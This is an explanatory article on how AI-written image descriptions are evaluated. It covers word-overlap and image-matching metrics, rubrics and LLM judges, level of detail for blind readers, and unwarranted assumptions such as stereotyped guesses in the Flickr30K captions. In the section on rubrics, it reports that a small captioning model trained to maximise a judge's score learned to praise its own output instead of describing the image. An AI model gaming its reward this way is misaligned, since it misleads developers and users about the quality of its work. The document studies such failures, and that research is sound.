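# Rubrics for judging AI image descriptions: detail, unwarranted assumptions and reductive language

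## Why an accurate image description can still be a bad one

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When someone uploads a photograph and types "Describe this image in detail", the model writes anywhere from a few words to several paragraphs, with no fixed list of things to cover. Two good descriptions of the same picture may share almost no words, which makes them hard to grade.

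People use these descriptions for quite different purposes. Screen readers speak alt text, the text that a web page stores alongside an image, to blind people in place of the picture. Museums and archives need descriptions of their holdings; Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, worked with 1,750 artworks for which the U.S. National Gallery of Art had published expert accessibility texts. Descriptions also let people search a photo collection by typing words, and they serve as training data. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, note that developers train new vision-language models and image generators on detailed captions, and that strong models now write many of those captions because expert annotation costs too much. One model's habits of description can then turn up in the next. (Researchers tend to call all of these texts "captions". Strictly, a caption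 accompanies an image, while alt text conveys what the image contains.)

Consider an invented photograph. A woman in a green apron sits in a black manual wheelchair at a market stall, putting yellow tulips into a metal bucket. She looks down at the flowers, so her expression is hard to make out. A man in a blue jacket stands behind her. Here are three descriptions of it, also invented:

- Bare: "A woman at a market stall."
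- Guessing: "A cheerful florist in a wheelchair arranges tulips at the stall she has run for years, while her husband keeps an eye on her."
- Wheelchair-only: "A wheelchair user sits in a black manual wheelchair with large rear wheels."

Nothing in the photograph contradicts any of these descriptions. The bare one would fit thousands of other pictures. The guessing one adds a mood, a career and a marriage, though the man could just as well be a customer. These are unwarranted assumptions, statements that the image neither contradicts nor supports well enough. A hallucination, by contrast, is a statement that the image contradicts, such as a mention of a dog when there is none. The wheelchair-only description contains more physical detail than the bare one but leaves out everything the woman is doing. Its fault is reductive language, wording that presents a person or object mainly as one trait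 or as a typical member of a category.

### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores compare a model's text with references, which are human-written descriptions of the same image. The simplest is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) explains that BLEU measures precision, the share of a text's words and short phrases that also occur in the references. BLEU caps the credit for repeating a word and penalizes texts that are too short. It doesn't directly measure recall, the share of the reference that the text covers.

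A made-up reference, "A woman in a wheelchair arranges flowers at a market stall", shows how this works with the version of BLEU that counts single words. All six words of the bare description occur in the reference, so its precision is 1, which the brevity penalty, $e^{1-11/6}$, reduces to 0.43. The guessing description matches on 7 of its 24 words, for 0.29, and the wheelchair-only description on 4 of 13, for 0.31. The bare description scores highest, and the other two score nearly the same although their faults are largely unrelated. A full and accurate description, "A woman in a green apron sits in a black wheelchair behind a market stall, putting yellow tulips into a metal bucket", matches on 8 of 22, for 0.36, which is still below the bare one. BLEU treats accurate details that are missing from the reference, such as "apron" and "bucket", the same as guesses such as "cheerful" and "husband".

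Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a score specifically for image descriptions. It gives each phrase a weight that rises with its frequency in the sentence and falls with the number of images whose references contain it, so that "wheelchair" counts for more than "standing". With $g^n(c)$ as the list of weights for the $n$-word phrases in a candidate text $c$, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ as the references,

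$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, and the final score is an average over phrases of one to four words. The weighting probably raises the score of the wheelchair-only description, which uses a rare, heavily weighted word twice. It doesn't distinguish a guess from a true detail that the reference writers left out.

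Vedantam and colleagues observed that the description people like best is often not the most typical one, but they chose to measure typicality. They told reference writers to stick to the main aspects and avoid overly descriptive sentences. A description can therefore lose points for being better than the consensus, and if most writers mention only the wheelchair, the consensus is itself reductive. References from sighted writers can also miss what blind readers want to know.

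Shared phrasing can also make captions of unrelated scenes score as similar. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, cite two real captions, one about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field, which score as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". They also compared automatic scores with human ratings of the systems in a 2015 captioning competition. BLEU, in its usual four-word version, had a correlation of −0.63 with people's ratings of detail, so systems with more detailed captions tended to score lower. CIDEr's correlation was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few systems.

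That result came from captions of about ten words. Sarto and colleagues had newer models describe the same images briefly and then at their default length. InstructBLIP's CIDEr score fell from 142.2 at about 10 words to 2.8 at about 43, mostly because the longer text no longer resembled the short reference captions. Longer output may also contain more errors, but not enough to explain a fifty-fold drop. Human captions, scored against other people's captions of the same images, got only 87.6.

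### Matching objects and matching images

SPICE was Anderson and colleagues' attempt to compare meaning instead of wording. A parser turns each text into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations. The made-up reference yields entries such as "woman", "wheelchair", "woman in wheelchair" and "woman arranges flowers". The program then matches entries, allowing for synonyms, and computes

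$$\text{SPICE}=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the candidate's entries that match the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's entries that the candidate covers. This was real progress. In the competition data, SPICE correlated at 0.88 with people's overall judgments, against 0.43 for CIDEr.

But the calculation never uses the image. An unmatched "husband" lowers the score exactly as much as an unmatched "apron". The bare description has high precision and poor recall, the guessing one loses precision because it invents details, and the one that describes only the wheelchair does poorly on both, partly because it makes true statements about wheels. A single combined score doesn't show these differences.

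Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dropped the references and brought the image back in. Their score relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers, $v$, and a text into another, $c$; its training pushed the lists for true pairs towards the same direction. The score is then

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

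On literal captions, this metric agreed with human ratings better than SPICE, with a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.45 on one standard dataset. It is good at detecting text that belongs to a different picture. None of the three market descriptions has that fault, since each names things in the photograph. The word "husband" may even partly match the image because a man is standing behind a woman.

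Hessel and colleagues' own test of CLIPScore on news photographs suggests that it is bad at judging claims that an image cannot settle. CLIPScore matched people's choices between pairs of machine-written captions 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. METEOR, a word-overlap score, matched them 93% of the time. CLIPScore's most common failures involved captions that nobody could verify from the picture alone. For one photograph of a room, it gave "The dining room at Elle Decor" the higher score, although annotators preferred a caption mentioning the Junior League of New York.

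Object-hallucination checks are narrower. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known, CHAIR, which divides the number of hallucinated objects in a caption by the number of objects the caption mentions. It uses human captions and object labels to determine which objects are in the image, and covers 80 object types. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the paper's main test set contained a hallucinated object, and models trained to maximise CIDEr often hallucinated more. Researchers still use CHAIR; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions. It finds no errors in any of the three market descriptions because its 80 types don't include wheelchairs, moods or marriages.

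### ContextRef

*ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) gave scores like CLIPScore, which need no references, a much harder test. The models tested are now old, but the design is still worth knowing because it shows how a metric can agree with people on average and still fail in ways no person would.

The study used 204 images from English Wikipedia, with the alt text that editors had written and the surrounding articles, because the right description depends on the article. A sculpture in a park needs a close description in an article on sculptures, but perhaps only a passing mention in one on photographic composition. An average of 3.8 sighted participants rated each description before and after seeing the image. They judged the description's overall quality, how well they could imagine the picture, whether the text covered what was relevant, whether it included anything unnecessary,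 how much it added to the article, and whether they understood why the image was there.

Most metrics correlated at about 0.4 with the overall ratings people gave after seeing the image. But no metric correlated significantly with the ratings for unnecessary extras, the question closest to the fault in the description that guesses.

The other half of the benchmark is ten robustness checks. Each alters an example so that the description becomes worse or no longer fits, and a sound metric should lower its score every time. The table gives the percentage of held-out cases in which the score fell for each of two metrics, before and after extra training. The CLIP metric measures similarity and also takes the article into account. Frozen measures likelihood, the probability a language model assigns to the text given the image.

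| Check | What changes | CLIP, before → after | Frozen, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled descriptions | Text comes from another image | 100 → 100 | 66.7 → 69.2 |
| Shuffled contexts | Article comes from another image | 43.9 → 48.8 | 58.5 → 65.9 |
| Shuffled words | Word order becomes random | 67.6 → 91.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Proper names | Plausible wrong names and dates | 76.2 → 81.0 | 85.7 → 85.7 |
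| Frequent errors | Wrong colours, clothes or ages | 89.3 → 89.3 | 71.4 → 75.0 |
| "Frankenstein" images | A conspicuous new object in the image | 100 → 100 | 53.7 → 53.7 |
| Short continuation | A language model rewrites the second half | 78.1 → 90.2 | 61.0 → 63.4 |
| Long continuation | A language model adds a sentence | 65.9 → 100 | 2.4 → 9.8 |
| Irrelevant ending | An unrelated encyclopedia sentence | 80.5 → 100 | 2.4 → 19.5 |
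| Exact repetition | The same text twice | 65.9 → 100 | 0 → 0 |

No off-the-shelf metric passed all ten tests. Pasting a description in twice never lowered its Frozen score, because repeated text is easy to predict and so gets a high probability whether or not it relates to the picture. Further training on the altered examples and the human ratings fixed many of the CLIP metric's failures, but lowered its correlation with people's overall ratings from 0.36 to 0.30. Even then, it did about as well as chance on examples with the wrong article.

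The long continuation resembles the guessing description. A Frankenstein image adds something the description does not mention, which makes the description incomplete. None of the ten resembles the wheelchair-only description, so a metric could pass the whole benchmark and still give that description a high score.

### Rubrics, raters and judges

Rubrics have largely replaced these metrics for long descriptions. A rubric is a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each one. Each quality it scores separately, such as level of detail, is called a dimension, and the wording or example that defines a given score is called an anchor. The raters who apply the rubric are usually people. A language or vision-language model used as a rater is called an LLM judge.

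The definitions of the scores on a rating scale deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. One of the datasets on which Hessel and colleagues validated CLIPScore uses a four-point scale that defines the top score as "caption describes the image without any errors". The bare description and the wheelchair-only one would both earn a 4 on that scale. A metric that agreed perfectly with those raters would therefore measure only errors.

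LLM judges can read a long text and respond to its meaning, and they do well on short captions. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), an open judge model with 8 billion parameters and access to references had a rank correlation of 0.335 with human scores, slightly above the 0.311 for human raters. Long descriptions are harder. On the National Gallery artworks, Ananthram and colleagues found that GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.54 for agreement with overall human preferences, while Qwen3, a smaller open model, scored 0.29, below the 0.46 of the ten-year-old metric SPICE. Their own metric, which uses SPICE-style scene graphs to specify what a language model should check, reached 0.60. *CapProbe* (2026) notes that judges systematically favour longer and more fluent text, and the guessing description is the longest of the three. *CapProbe*'s alternative has a language model answer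 questions about the image from the description alone, which rewards useful content but does not penalise a guess that no question covers.

Asking a judge for a single overall score is risky. Huang and colleagues trained small captioning models to maximise a judge's 0–10 quality score, and one model learned to praise its own output instead of describing the image. It scored highly but won only 7.8% of comparisons with its untrained version. To fix this, they used a separate rubric for each image, with pass/fail criteria that gave more weight to worse failures. For a photograph of a cake, one criterion is whether the description includes the words iced on it.

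*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of item on a larger scale, with 10,718 true-or-false criteria for 1,038 images. A caption with one disastrous mistake can still average well, so the paper's scoring sets the whole score to zero after a single failure on an essential fact. The best model got 70% and the 2024 version of GPT-4o got 13%, on images where older benchmarks would have shown much smaller gaps. For the market photograph, criteria in this style might require the description to mention the woman, the wheelchair, the tulips and the stall. The description that guesses would meet all four, and would lose nothing for its guess about the husband unless someone had written a criterion against it.

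## Level of detail: length, coverage and specificity

When a rubric includes a 1-to-5 score for "level of detail", some raters will go by the number of words in the description. Others will go by coverage, the share of what matters in the image that the description mentions, or by specificity, how well the description distinguishes its image from other possible images. These three tend to rise together, which is presumably why so many people measure length and call it detail. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, trace this habit through preference studies, dataset papers and accessibility guidelines, and cite an earlier paper by two of them as an example.

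A description can get longer without covering more. Suppose ten facts matter in the market photograph: the woman, her apron and its green colour, the wheelchair, the stall, the tulips and their yellow colour, the bucket, the man, and his blue jacket. "A woman at a market stall" covers two of them in six words. "In this scene, one can see a woman who is currently located at a stall in a market" covers the same two in 18.

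### Longer descriptions usually cover more

*CapProbe* puts numbers on coverage for 13 models, nine of them released in 2026. Software first divides each of 346 images into regions, background included. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write multiple-choice questions about every region, and human annotators check them, which leaves about 74 questions per image. Each model under test then gets the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." The judge model answers each question from that text or marks it as not mentioned. If there are $M$ questions, and the judge declines $U$ of them and answers $C$ correctly, then

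$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{M-U}{M},\qquad \text{Overall accuracy}=\frac{C}{M}.$$

Coverage in this sense includes questions the judge got wrong, but this hardly matters here because, for every model, 93–94% of the judge's answers were right.

The table shows selected results. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Density is overall accuracy (as a fraction) divided by the number of tokens, times 1,000, averaged over images.

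| Model | Tokens per description | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 2.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 303 | 59.9% | 2.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 409 | 59.4% | 1.51 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 409 | 66.3% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 553 | 65.7% | 1.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 1.34 |

Length is a rough proxy for coverage. The model with the shortest descriptions covers the least and the one with the longest covers the most, but length is unreliable for comparing models that are closer together. Two Qwen models both average 409 tokens but differ by seven points in coverage, and Kimi K2.5 matches one of them with a quarter fewer tokens.

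Density exposes padding, but it would make a bad target because the first few words of any description convey the most information for their length, and a model that maximised density would stop after them. If "A woman at a market stall" let the judge answer five of 74 questions correctly, its density would be about 9.7, nearly four times GPT-4o's.

The coverage figures also depend on which models write the questions and which model answers them as judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks first, helped to write the questions, and *CapProbe* acknowledges that they may favor the way it describes images. Gemini's overall accuracy fell from 68.7% to 43.3% with a smaller judge, but rose to 78.2% with another small judge that declined fewer questions. The top three models stayed in the same order, so the figures are useful for ranking models under one judge but for little else.

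### Specificity and the contrast set

Kapur and colleagues take their definition of specificity from logic. "Small red chair" is true in fewer situations than "red chair", so it is more specific. Likewise, a description of an image is more specific if it truthfully describes fewer possible images.

Nobody can check every possible image, so they use a contrast set, a finite collection of alternatives to the target image. CLIPScore, the image–text similarity score from the previous section, measures how well the description fits the target and how well it fits each alternative. Sorting the images by score gives the target a position, and that position is the measure of specificity. In symbols, with $d$ for the description, $t$ for the target, $A$ for the contrast set and $s$ for CLIPScore,

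$$\text{rank}(d)=1+\#\{\,j\in A : s(d,j)>s(d,t)\,\}.$$

The symbol # means "the number of". At rank 1, no alternative fits the description better than the target does. A lower rank means the description is more specific.

Here is a small example with made-up scores for the market photograph and five alternatives.

| Description | Words | Facts covered | Market photo | Fish stall | Market crowd | Florist's shop | Wheelchair in a park | Tulip field | Rank |
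|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman at a market stall." | 6 | 2 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3 |
| "In this scene, one can see a woman…" | 18 | 2 of 10 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 3 |
| "A woman in a wheelchair puts yellow tulips into a bucket." | 11 | 5 of 10 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1 |
| "A wheelchair user sits in a black manual wheelchair with large rear wheels." | 13 | 1 of 10 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 2 |

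Padding the first description triples its length but leaves its rank at 3, as the definition implies. The last row is more worrying. It covers only one fact but still ranks better than the bare description, because wheelchairs are rare among the alternatives. Mentioning a rare trait is an easy way to get a good rank, so a model that maximised specificity might well learn to describe people by whatever makes them unusual.

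The ranks also depend on the contrast set. "A woman" would be specific enough for rank 1 against five pictures of giraffes, while the tulip description might come last against five pictures of florists in wheelchairs. Kapur and colleagues give a more realistic example. If their photo collection contains few green walls, "a bathroom with a green wall" will count as more specific than "a bathroom with two toilet seats", though two toilet seats are surely rarer in the real world.

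### Padding against content

To test the idea, Kapur and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection in which each image comes with five short human descriptions. They used one description of each image as the original. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote two longer versions without seeing the image. The verbose version restates the original in more words, and the composite version merges the facts from all five descriptions. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the composite version adds that they are young, sit next to each other and are using Nintendo Wii controllers with wheels. The verbose version adds only phrases such as "in the current situation". GPT-4o-mini also described each image directly.

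Thirty people then saw images with pairs of descriptions and chose the one they would want if they couldn't see the image. They preferred the composite version to the original and also to the verbose version, in pairs chosen to have similar lengths. But the instructions had told them to consider that some long descriptions contain less information than shorter ones. Kapur and colleagues included this warning because raters tend to use length as a shortcut. The precaution is sensible, but it means the study shows what people prefer after being warned about padding. The participants could also see the pictures, which the intended readers of alt text often can't.

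The ranks agreed with these preferences. Among 4,999 alternatives, the target's mean rank was 7.9 for GPT-4o-mini's own descriptions, 12.2 for the composite ones, 26.8 for the originals and 34.2 for the verbose ones. The original and verbose versions state the same facts, so they should have tied. Kapur and colleagues suspect that CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, was trained on the COCO captions and so scores the original wording higher.

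The composite versions were longer than the originals, but with length held constant statistically, they still ranked about 17 places better than the originals and 21 places better than the verbose versions. Longer texts tended to be more specific only among the human originals. People seem to write more when they have more to add, whereas GPT-4o-mini does not. Individual ranks varied a great deal, and whether a text was composite or verbose explained only 1.8% more of the variation than length alone did. The measure can therefore compare two large sets of descriptions but not grade a single description. Comparisons between sets are quite robust, since the four types kept their order even with three alternatives per image instead of 4,999.

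False details usually worsen results. GPT-4o-mini changed one detail in each of 37 hand-checked composite descriptions to contradict the original, and the mean rank worsened from 17 to 31. The test didn't include guesses that the image neither confirms nor contradicts, such as "her husband".

Kapur and colleagues also tried two ways of making GPT-4o-mini write less. Telling it to be as concise as possible improved its mean rank by about two places. Capping it at 200 characters ranked about ten places worse than asking for concision. They suggest that a model asked for concision selects the most distinctive facts, while a cap may make it cut arbitrarily. That may be right, but the "concise" descriptions were still fairly long. In one example, a living room, the instruction shortened the description only from 118 words to 98. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, and Kapur and colleagues had to exclude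 longer texts, so their result covers only images that the model described more briefly. Because of the same limit, their method can't score most detailed descriptions from current models unless CLIP is replaced with a scorer that accepts longer texts.

### Asking people, then training a metric

In 2024, researchers who wanted to grade long descriptions mostly had to ask people. Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) did this with unusual care in *ImageInWords*. At Google, they had successive annotators correct and extend drafts from a vision-language model, producing 9,018 descriptions that averaged 217 tokens. The guidelines banned filler such as "in this image" and "we can see", which Garg and colleagues had found plenty of elsewhere. For example, others could combine material from DCI, an earlier dataset, into texts of over a thousand words, but only with filler and repeated sentences.

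For the comparison, raters saw an image with two descriptions and judged which was better, marginally or substantially, on five qualities. Comprehensiveness meant whether the description covered all the key information and objects. Specificity meant how much detail it gave about each of them. (The others were hallucinations, the quality of the opening lines as a summary, and whether the text seemed human.)

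Raters strongly preferred the new descriptions to those in DCI and in DOCCI, another human-written set. Against DOCCI, they found the new text more comprehensive for 52% of images and less comprehensive for 10%, with 38% ties. On specificity, they favoured the new text for 87% and the old for 5%, with 8% ties. Raters evidently distinguished the two qualities, since descriptions that mentioned the same things often differed in how much they added about each. But the new texts were also about 60% longer on average than DOCCI's, and the rating procedure didn't control for that. Garg and colleagues made one check on length, using descriptions from models trained on each dataset. They gave an image generator only the first sentence of each description, then the first two, and so on. At every step, people ranked the pictures generated from the ImageInWords model's descriptions as closest to the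 originals.

More detail also gave the models more chances to be wrong. The model trained on ImageInWords did much better on specificity than the same model trained on DCI, but somewhat worse on hallucinations.

*ImageInWords* uses "specificity" in a different sense from Kapur and colleagues. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) measures something closer to the *ImageInWords* sense: the average number of attributes and relations per object, alongside the share of objects that the text mentions. A description can have many attributes per object and still fit thousands of images if the attributes are common ones. *SPECI* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds another meaning. It breaks a caption into small facts and, among other things, checks how fine-grained the words are using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to particular.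 "Tulip" therefore scores higher than "flower", regardless of what the other images show. Specificity scores from two papers are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

Each side-by-side comparison took 15 to 20 minutes, so rating the 412 pairs that Garg and colleagues released would take more than 100 hours even with one rater per pair. They called for automatic metrics to replace human raters.

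*DEETS* (Onoe, Joren and colleagues, 2025) presents a metric for descriptions of over 100 words that needs no reference text. Its training data consist of images with two captions each, one from a model and one that a person rewrote to fix errors and add details. A metric can learn from these pairs how people improve descriptions. The DEETS score combines correctness and richness, and Onoe and colleagues report that it tracks human ratings well. Its agreement with a ranking from a text-based retrieval task was moderate, with rank correlations of 0.398 (Spearman's ρ) and 0.287 (Kendall's τ), where 1 would be perfect agreement. Retrieval means finding the right item from a text, so the task closely resembles the contrast-set test.

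People who add details usually make a text longer, so a metric trained on their rewrites could learn to reward length unless something in the training prevents it. Readers also can't tell from a combined score whether a description lost points for an error or for an omission. Other metrics break descriptions into parts, as Ananthram and colleagues do with scene graphs, or score several qualities separately, as *VELA* (2025) does.

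### Hard cases

A long description with little information is the easiest of the hard cases to score, because padding doesn't raise coverage or specificity and it lowers density. Raters, human or machine, may still reward the padding. A rubric can guard against this by having them list the facts in a description before they score it.

The two-word description "Mona Lisa" is about as specific as a description can be, because it picks out one painting from all the images in the world. A reader who knows the painting needs little more, but the description tells other readers nothing about the woman, her folded hands or the landscape behind her. Specificity measures whether someone could find the image. People who ask for a description often want to know what the image looks like, and coverage is a better measure of that.

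True but irrelevant details are a harder problem, because neither measure discounts them. Kapur and colleagues compare two details, a red-roofed house in the background and a person wearing a hat in the foreground. Whichever is rarer in the contrast set adds more specificity, even if the reader cares only about the person. Coverage has the same problem if it counts every fact equally. In the market photograph, the man's blue jacket matters to someone looking for him but hardly at all to someone reading about the price of tulips. Kapur and colleagues say that they leave relevance out, and warn that a maximally specific description could list every visible object and be unreadable.

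### How much detail is right

The STM Association's *Alt Text Writing Guide for Scientific and Scholarly Images* (2026), which a group of scholarly publishers released in November, caps its sample descriptions at 400 characters, including spaces. The group looked at descriptions of a range of images and judged this long enough for complex images and short enough to follow easily through a screen reader. The guide recommends a separate long description for images that need more, and allows much shorter alt text when the caption or surrounding text already describes the image. It notes that the same image might need quite different descriptions in an undergraduate textbook and in a journal for practitioners.

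The character limit is a convention. Elsevier's *Journal author guide to alt text for images* allows 200 characters, plus a long text for complex figures. *Beyond OA article image description recommendation packet* (Rogers, Richard and colleagues, 2025) advises fewer than 125 because screen readers may cut off anything longer. A simple photograph can be described in some detail within 200 characters. This description covers all ten facts in 159: "A woman in a green apron sits in a black wheelchair behind a market stall, putting yellow tulips into a metal bucket. A man in a blue jacket stands behind her." A six-panel figure from a biology paper is much harder to fit within the limit.

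The main argument for shorter descriptions is that they save the listener time. Listeners can't skim a long paragraph as sighted readers can, so they have to wait for the relevant part. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 exchanges between 11 blind people and Be My AI, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them. The app's replies were typically ten times as long as what the users had typed or dictated, and it had no setting for length. Participants wanted the option of shorter answers when they were in a hurry. The researchers taught them to give instructions, such as telling the app that they only wanted to find the soup box and that it should leave out everything else. Difficult wording can also be a burden. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on describing art, notes that the strictest level of the WCAG web accessibility standard requires a simpler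 version of any text that demands more than lower secondary reading ability.

The argument for more detail is that people can interrupt a description that is too long, but may not realise when one leaves something out. *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026) describes a study with blind, low-vision and sighted scientists. When an AI tool summarised only some of the panels in a figure, a blind or low-vision participant concluded that the figure had fewer panels than it did. Another learned that black lines marked the subduction zones on a map, but not where those lines were, and found the information useless. However, participants also complained that dense descriptions were hard to take in.

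Preferences also vary with the material. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind or low-vision people compared professional audio descriptions of videos with AI-generated ones. They preferred the concise professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons and the AI version in the other 13, which is practically a tie. The AI version did best on travel, nature and instructional videos, where people valued its long lists of objects, settings and on-screen text.

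The case for rich description is strongest for training data. An image generator that learns from captions can connect words only with things the captions mention. *Lens* (2026), which describes a text-to-image model, therefore asked for captions of up to 500 words, detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the image. No one has to listen to these captions, so the argument about time doesn't apply. Errors still matter, because the generator learns from them too.

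For human readers, starting with a short description and letting them ask for more is an imperfect compromise, because some readers often get only the first description. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, one participant often wanted more than the first description gave, such as the size of a mug's handle relative to its body. But many others avoided asking follow-up questions, because repeated prompting took too long or because they didn't want to dictate in public.

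A short description should therefore at least indicate what it leaves out. The 24-character phrase "a figure with six panels" would have prevented the scientist's mistake about the missing panels.

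## Unwarranted assumptions: what a description adds beyond the image

A longer description has more room for guesses. "Her husband keeps an eye on her" adds a marriage and a motive that the market photograph doesn't show, and a rater who looks only for detail might give credit for both. Most such guesses are plausible and some are probably true, which makes them harder to spot than the mention of a dog that isn't in the picture.

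### Four classes of statement

A rater can break a description into separate statements and sort them into four classes.

| Class | Test | Market photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The rater can point to it | "She wears a green apron." |
| Reasonably inferred | The rater can name visible cues that favour it over the alternatives | "She works at the stall." |
| Unsupported | No visible cue favours it over the obvious alternatives | "The man is her husband." |
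| Contradicted | The image rules it out | "She is arranging red roses." |

Unsupported statements are the unwarranted assumptions, and contradicted statements are the hallucinations.

The hard part is telling a reasonable inference from an unsupported statement. It helps to ask how much more likely the visible cue would be if the statement were true than if some alternative were:

$$\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{statement})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{alternative})}$$

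People who work at a stall often wear aprons and handle the stock, and customers rarely do, so this ratio is high for "she works at the stall". A man might stand behind her whether he is her husband, her brother or a customer, so the ratio for "husband" is close to 1. That guess comes almost entirely from what the describer already believed about men and women who stand near each other. A statement can also be very probable without the photograph supporting it, such as that the woman has eaten something today.

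Whether the statement is true doesn't determine its class either. If the man really is her husband, the model simply guessed correctly. A reasonable inference can also be wrong. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) accept "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, although Las Vegas has an Eiffel Tower too. In *Can generative AI write contextual text descriptions?*, Abbott (2025) tested five models on a photograph of the Las Vegas replica of the Statue of Liberty. Gemini 2.0 Flash took it for the original, even though there was a roller coaster behind it. A rater has to weigh all the cues, including those that conflict with the most obvious reading.

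A photograph can contradict "a dog sits beside the stall" by showing empty ground there, but it can't contradict "she owns a dog" or most claims about people's feelings, pasts and relationships. A rubric that penalises only contradictions therefore misses nearly all such claims.

Few datasets separate all four classes. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) came fairly close, with labels for accurate text, inaccurate text and "analysis" (more subjective interpretation). Implausible analysis counted as inaccurate, but a plausible guess such as "her husband" would probably have been labelled analysis. In *FaithScore* (2023), annotators separated description from analysis and checked only the description for hallucinations.

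Newer datasets tend to use one label for both words that the image contradicts and words that it doesn't support. *HalluWord* (2026) does this, as does SHEEP, a collection by Mickus and colleagues of 20,000 answers, in four languages, to questions about images. A single label is reasonable if the aim is to flag text that needs correcting. But a model that mentions dogs that aren't in the image could get the same score as one that assumes a man is someone's husband, and their developers would need to fix different things.

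The two definitions are also easy to mix up. Mickus and colleagues told their human annotators to mark anything the image doesn't support. But they preselected examples with a model, Gemma 3, using a prompt that defined hallucinations as statements that contradict the image. Gemma's labels were right for only 46% to 66% of the texts, depending on which model or person had written them. The mismatch in definitions may explain some of the errors, though Mickus and colleagues didn't test this.

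### Guesses in the Flickr30K captions

The term goes back to a four-page workshop paper, *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (Van Miltenburg, 2016). Van Miltenburg looked at over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers, that researchers commonly used to train captioning models. The researchers had assumed that people who knew nothing about a photograph's context would describe only what it showed.

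One of the photographs shows a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. Nothing in the picture shows who manages whom, but two of the five crowdworkers who described it made the woman the subordinate. One wrote that a boss was scolding a female worker, and the other that the woman's boss was criticising her. A third wrote that a manager was discussing job performance with an employee, without saying which was which. The fourth described two employees of a company called Sonic talking about work, and the fifth wrote roughly what the picture shows.

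Van Miltenburg defined unwarranted inferences as statements that "go beyond what the visual data alone can tell us". Taken literally, this is too strict, since it takes some knowledge of the world even to recognise a wheelchair. The six categories are more useful:

| Category | Example from Flickr30K |
|---|---|
| Activity | The man is giving the woman a stern lecture |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, wherever the photograph was taken |
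| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastens his climbing harness in order to have fun |
| Relation | Older people with children are their parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

These came from leafing through part of the collection, so the paper can't say how common each kind is.

It did suggest that descriptions in several languages might make models rely less on what stands out to people in one country. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) then found the same habits among Dutch and German crowdworkers, who often called a woman with an infant the mother. For one photograph, workers in all three languages guessed that the woman was the grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

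Collecting more descriptions of each image dilutes an eccentric guess like the last one, but not a guess that most people share. It may even make shared guesses a bigger problem, because CIDEr rewards agreement with the references, so a model could gain points by calling the bald man a boss. Agreement among describers is weak evidence that a statement is warranted, because they may all share a stereotype.

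Van Miltenburg wanted to keep the guesses in the data, because removing them would have made it less like real human description, and proposed that models learn two separate layers, one for what is in the image and one for how people interpret it.

### What counts as enough evidence

For emotions, it is fairly easy to tell what is visible from what is inferred. A smile is visible, and happiness is an inference. *VIBE* (2025), a paper on describing social situations in video, calls these the visual cue and its interpretation, and uses the prompt to control how much interpretation a model may add. At the lowest level, the model may report raised eyebrows and pursed lips but not what they mean. A smile can also suggest sadness when it appears with tears and a down-turned mouth. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests separately for getting the cue wrong and for drawing the wrong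 emotion from a correct cue. "Cheerful" in the market description has no cue to support it, because the woman's expression is hard to make out.

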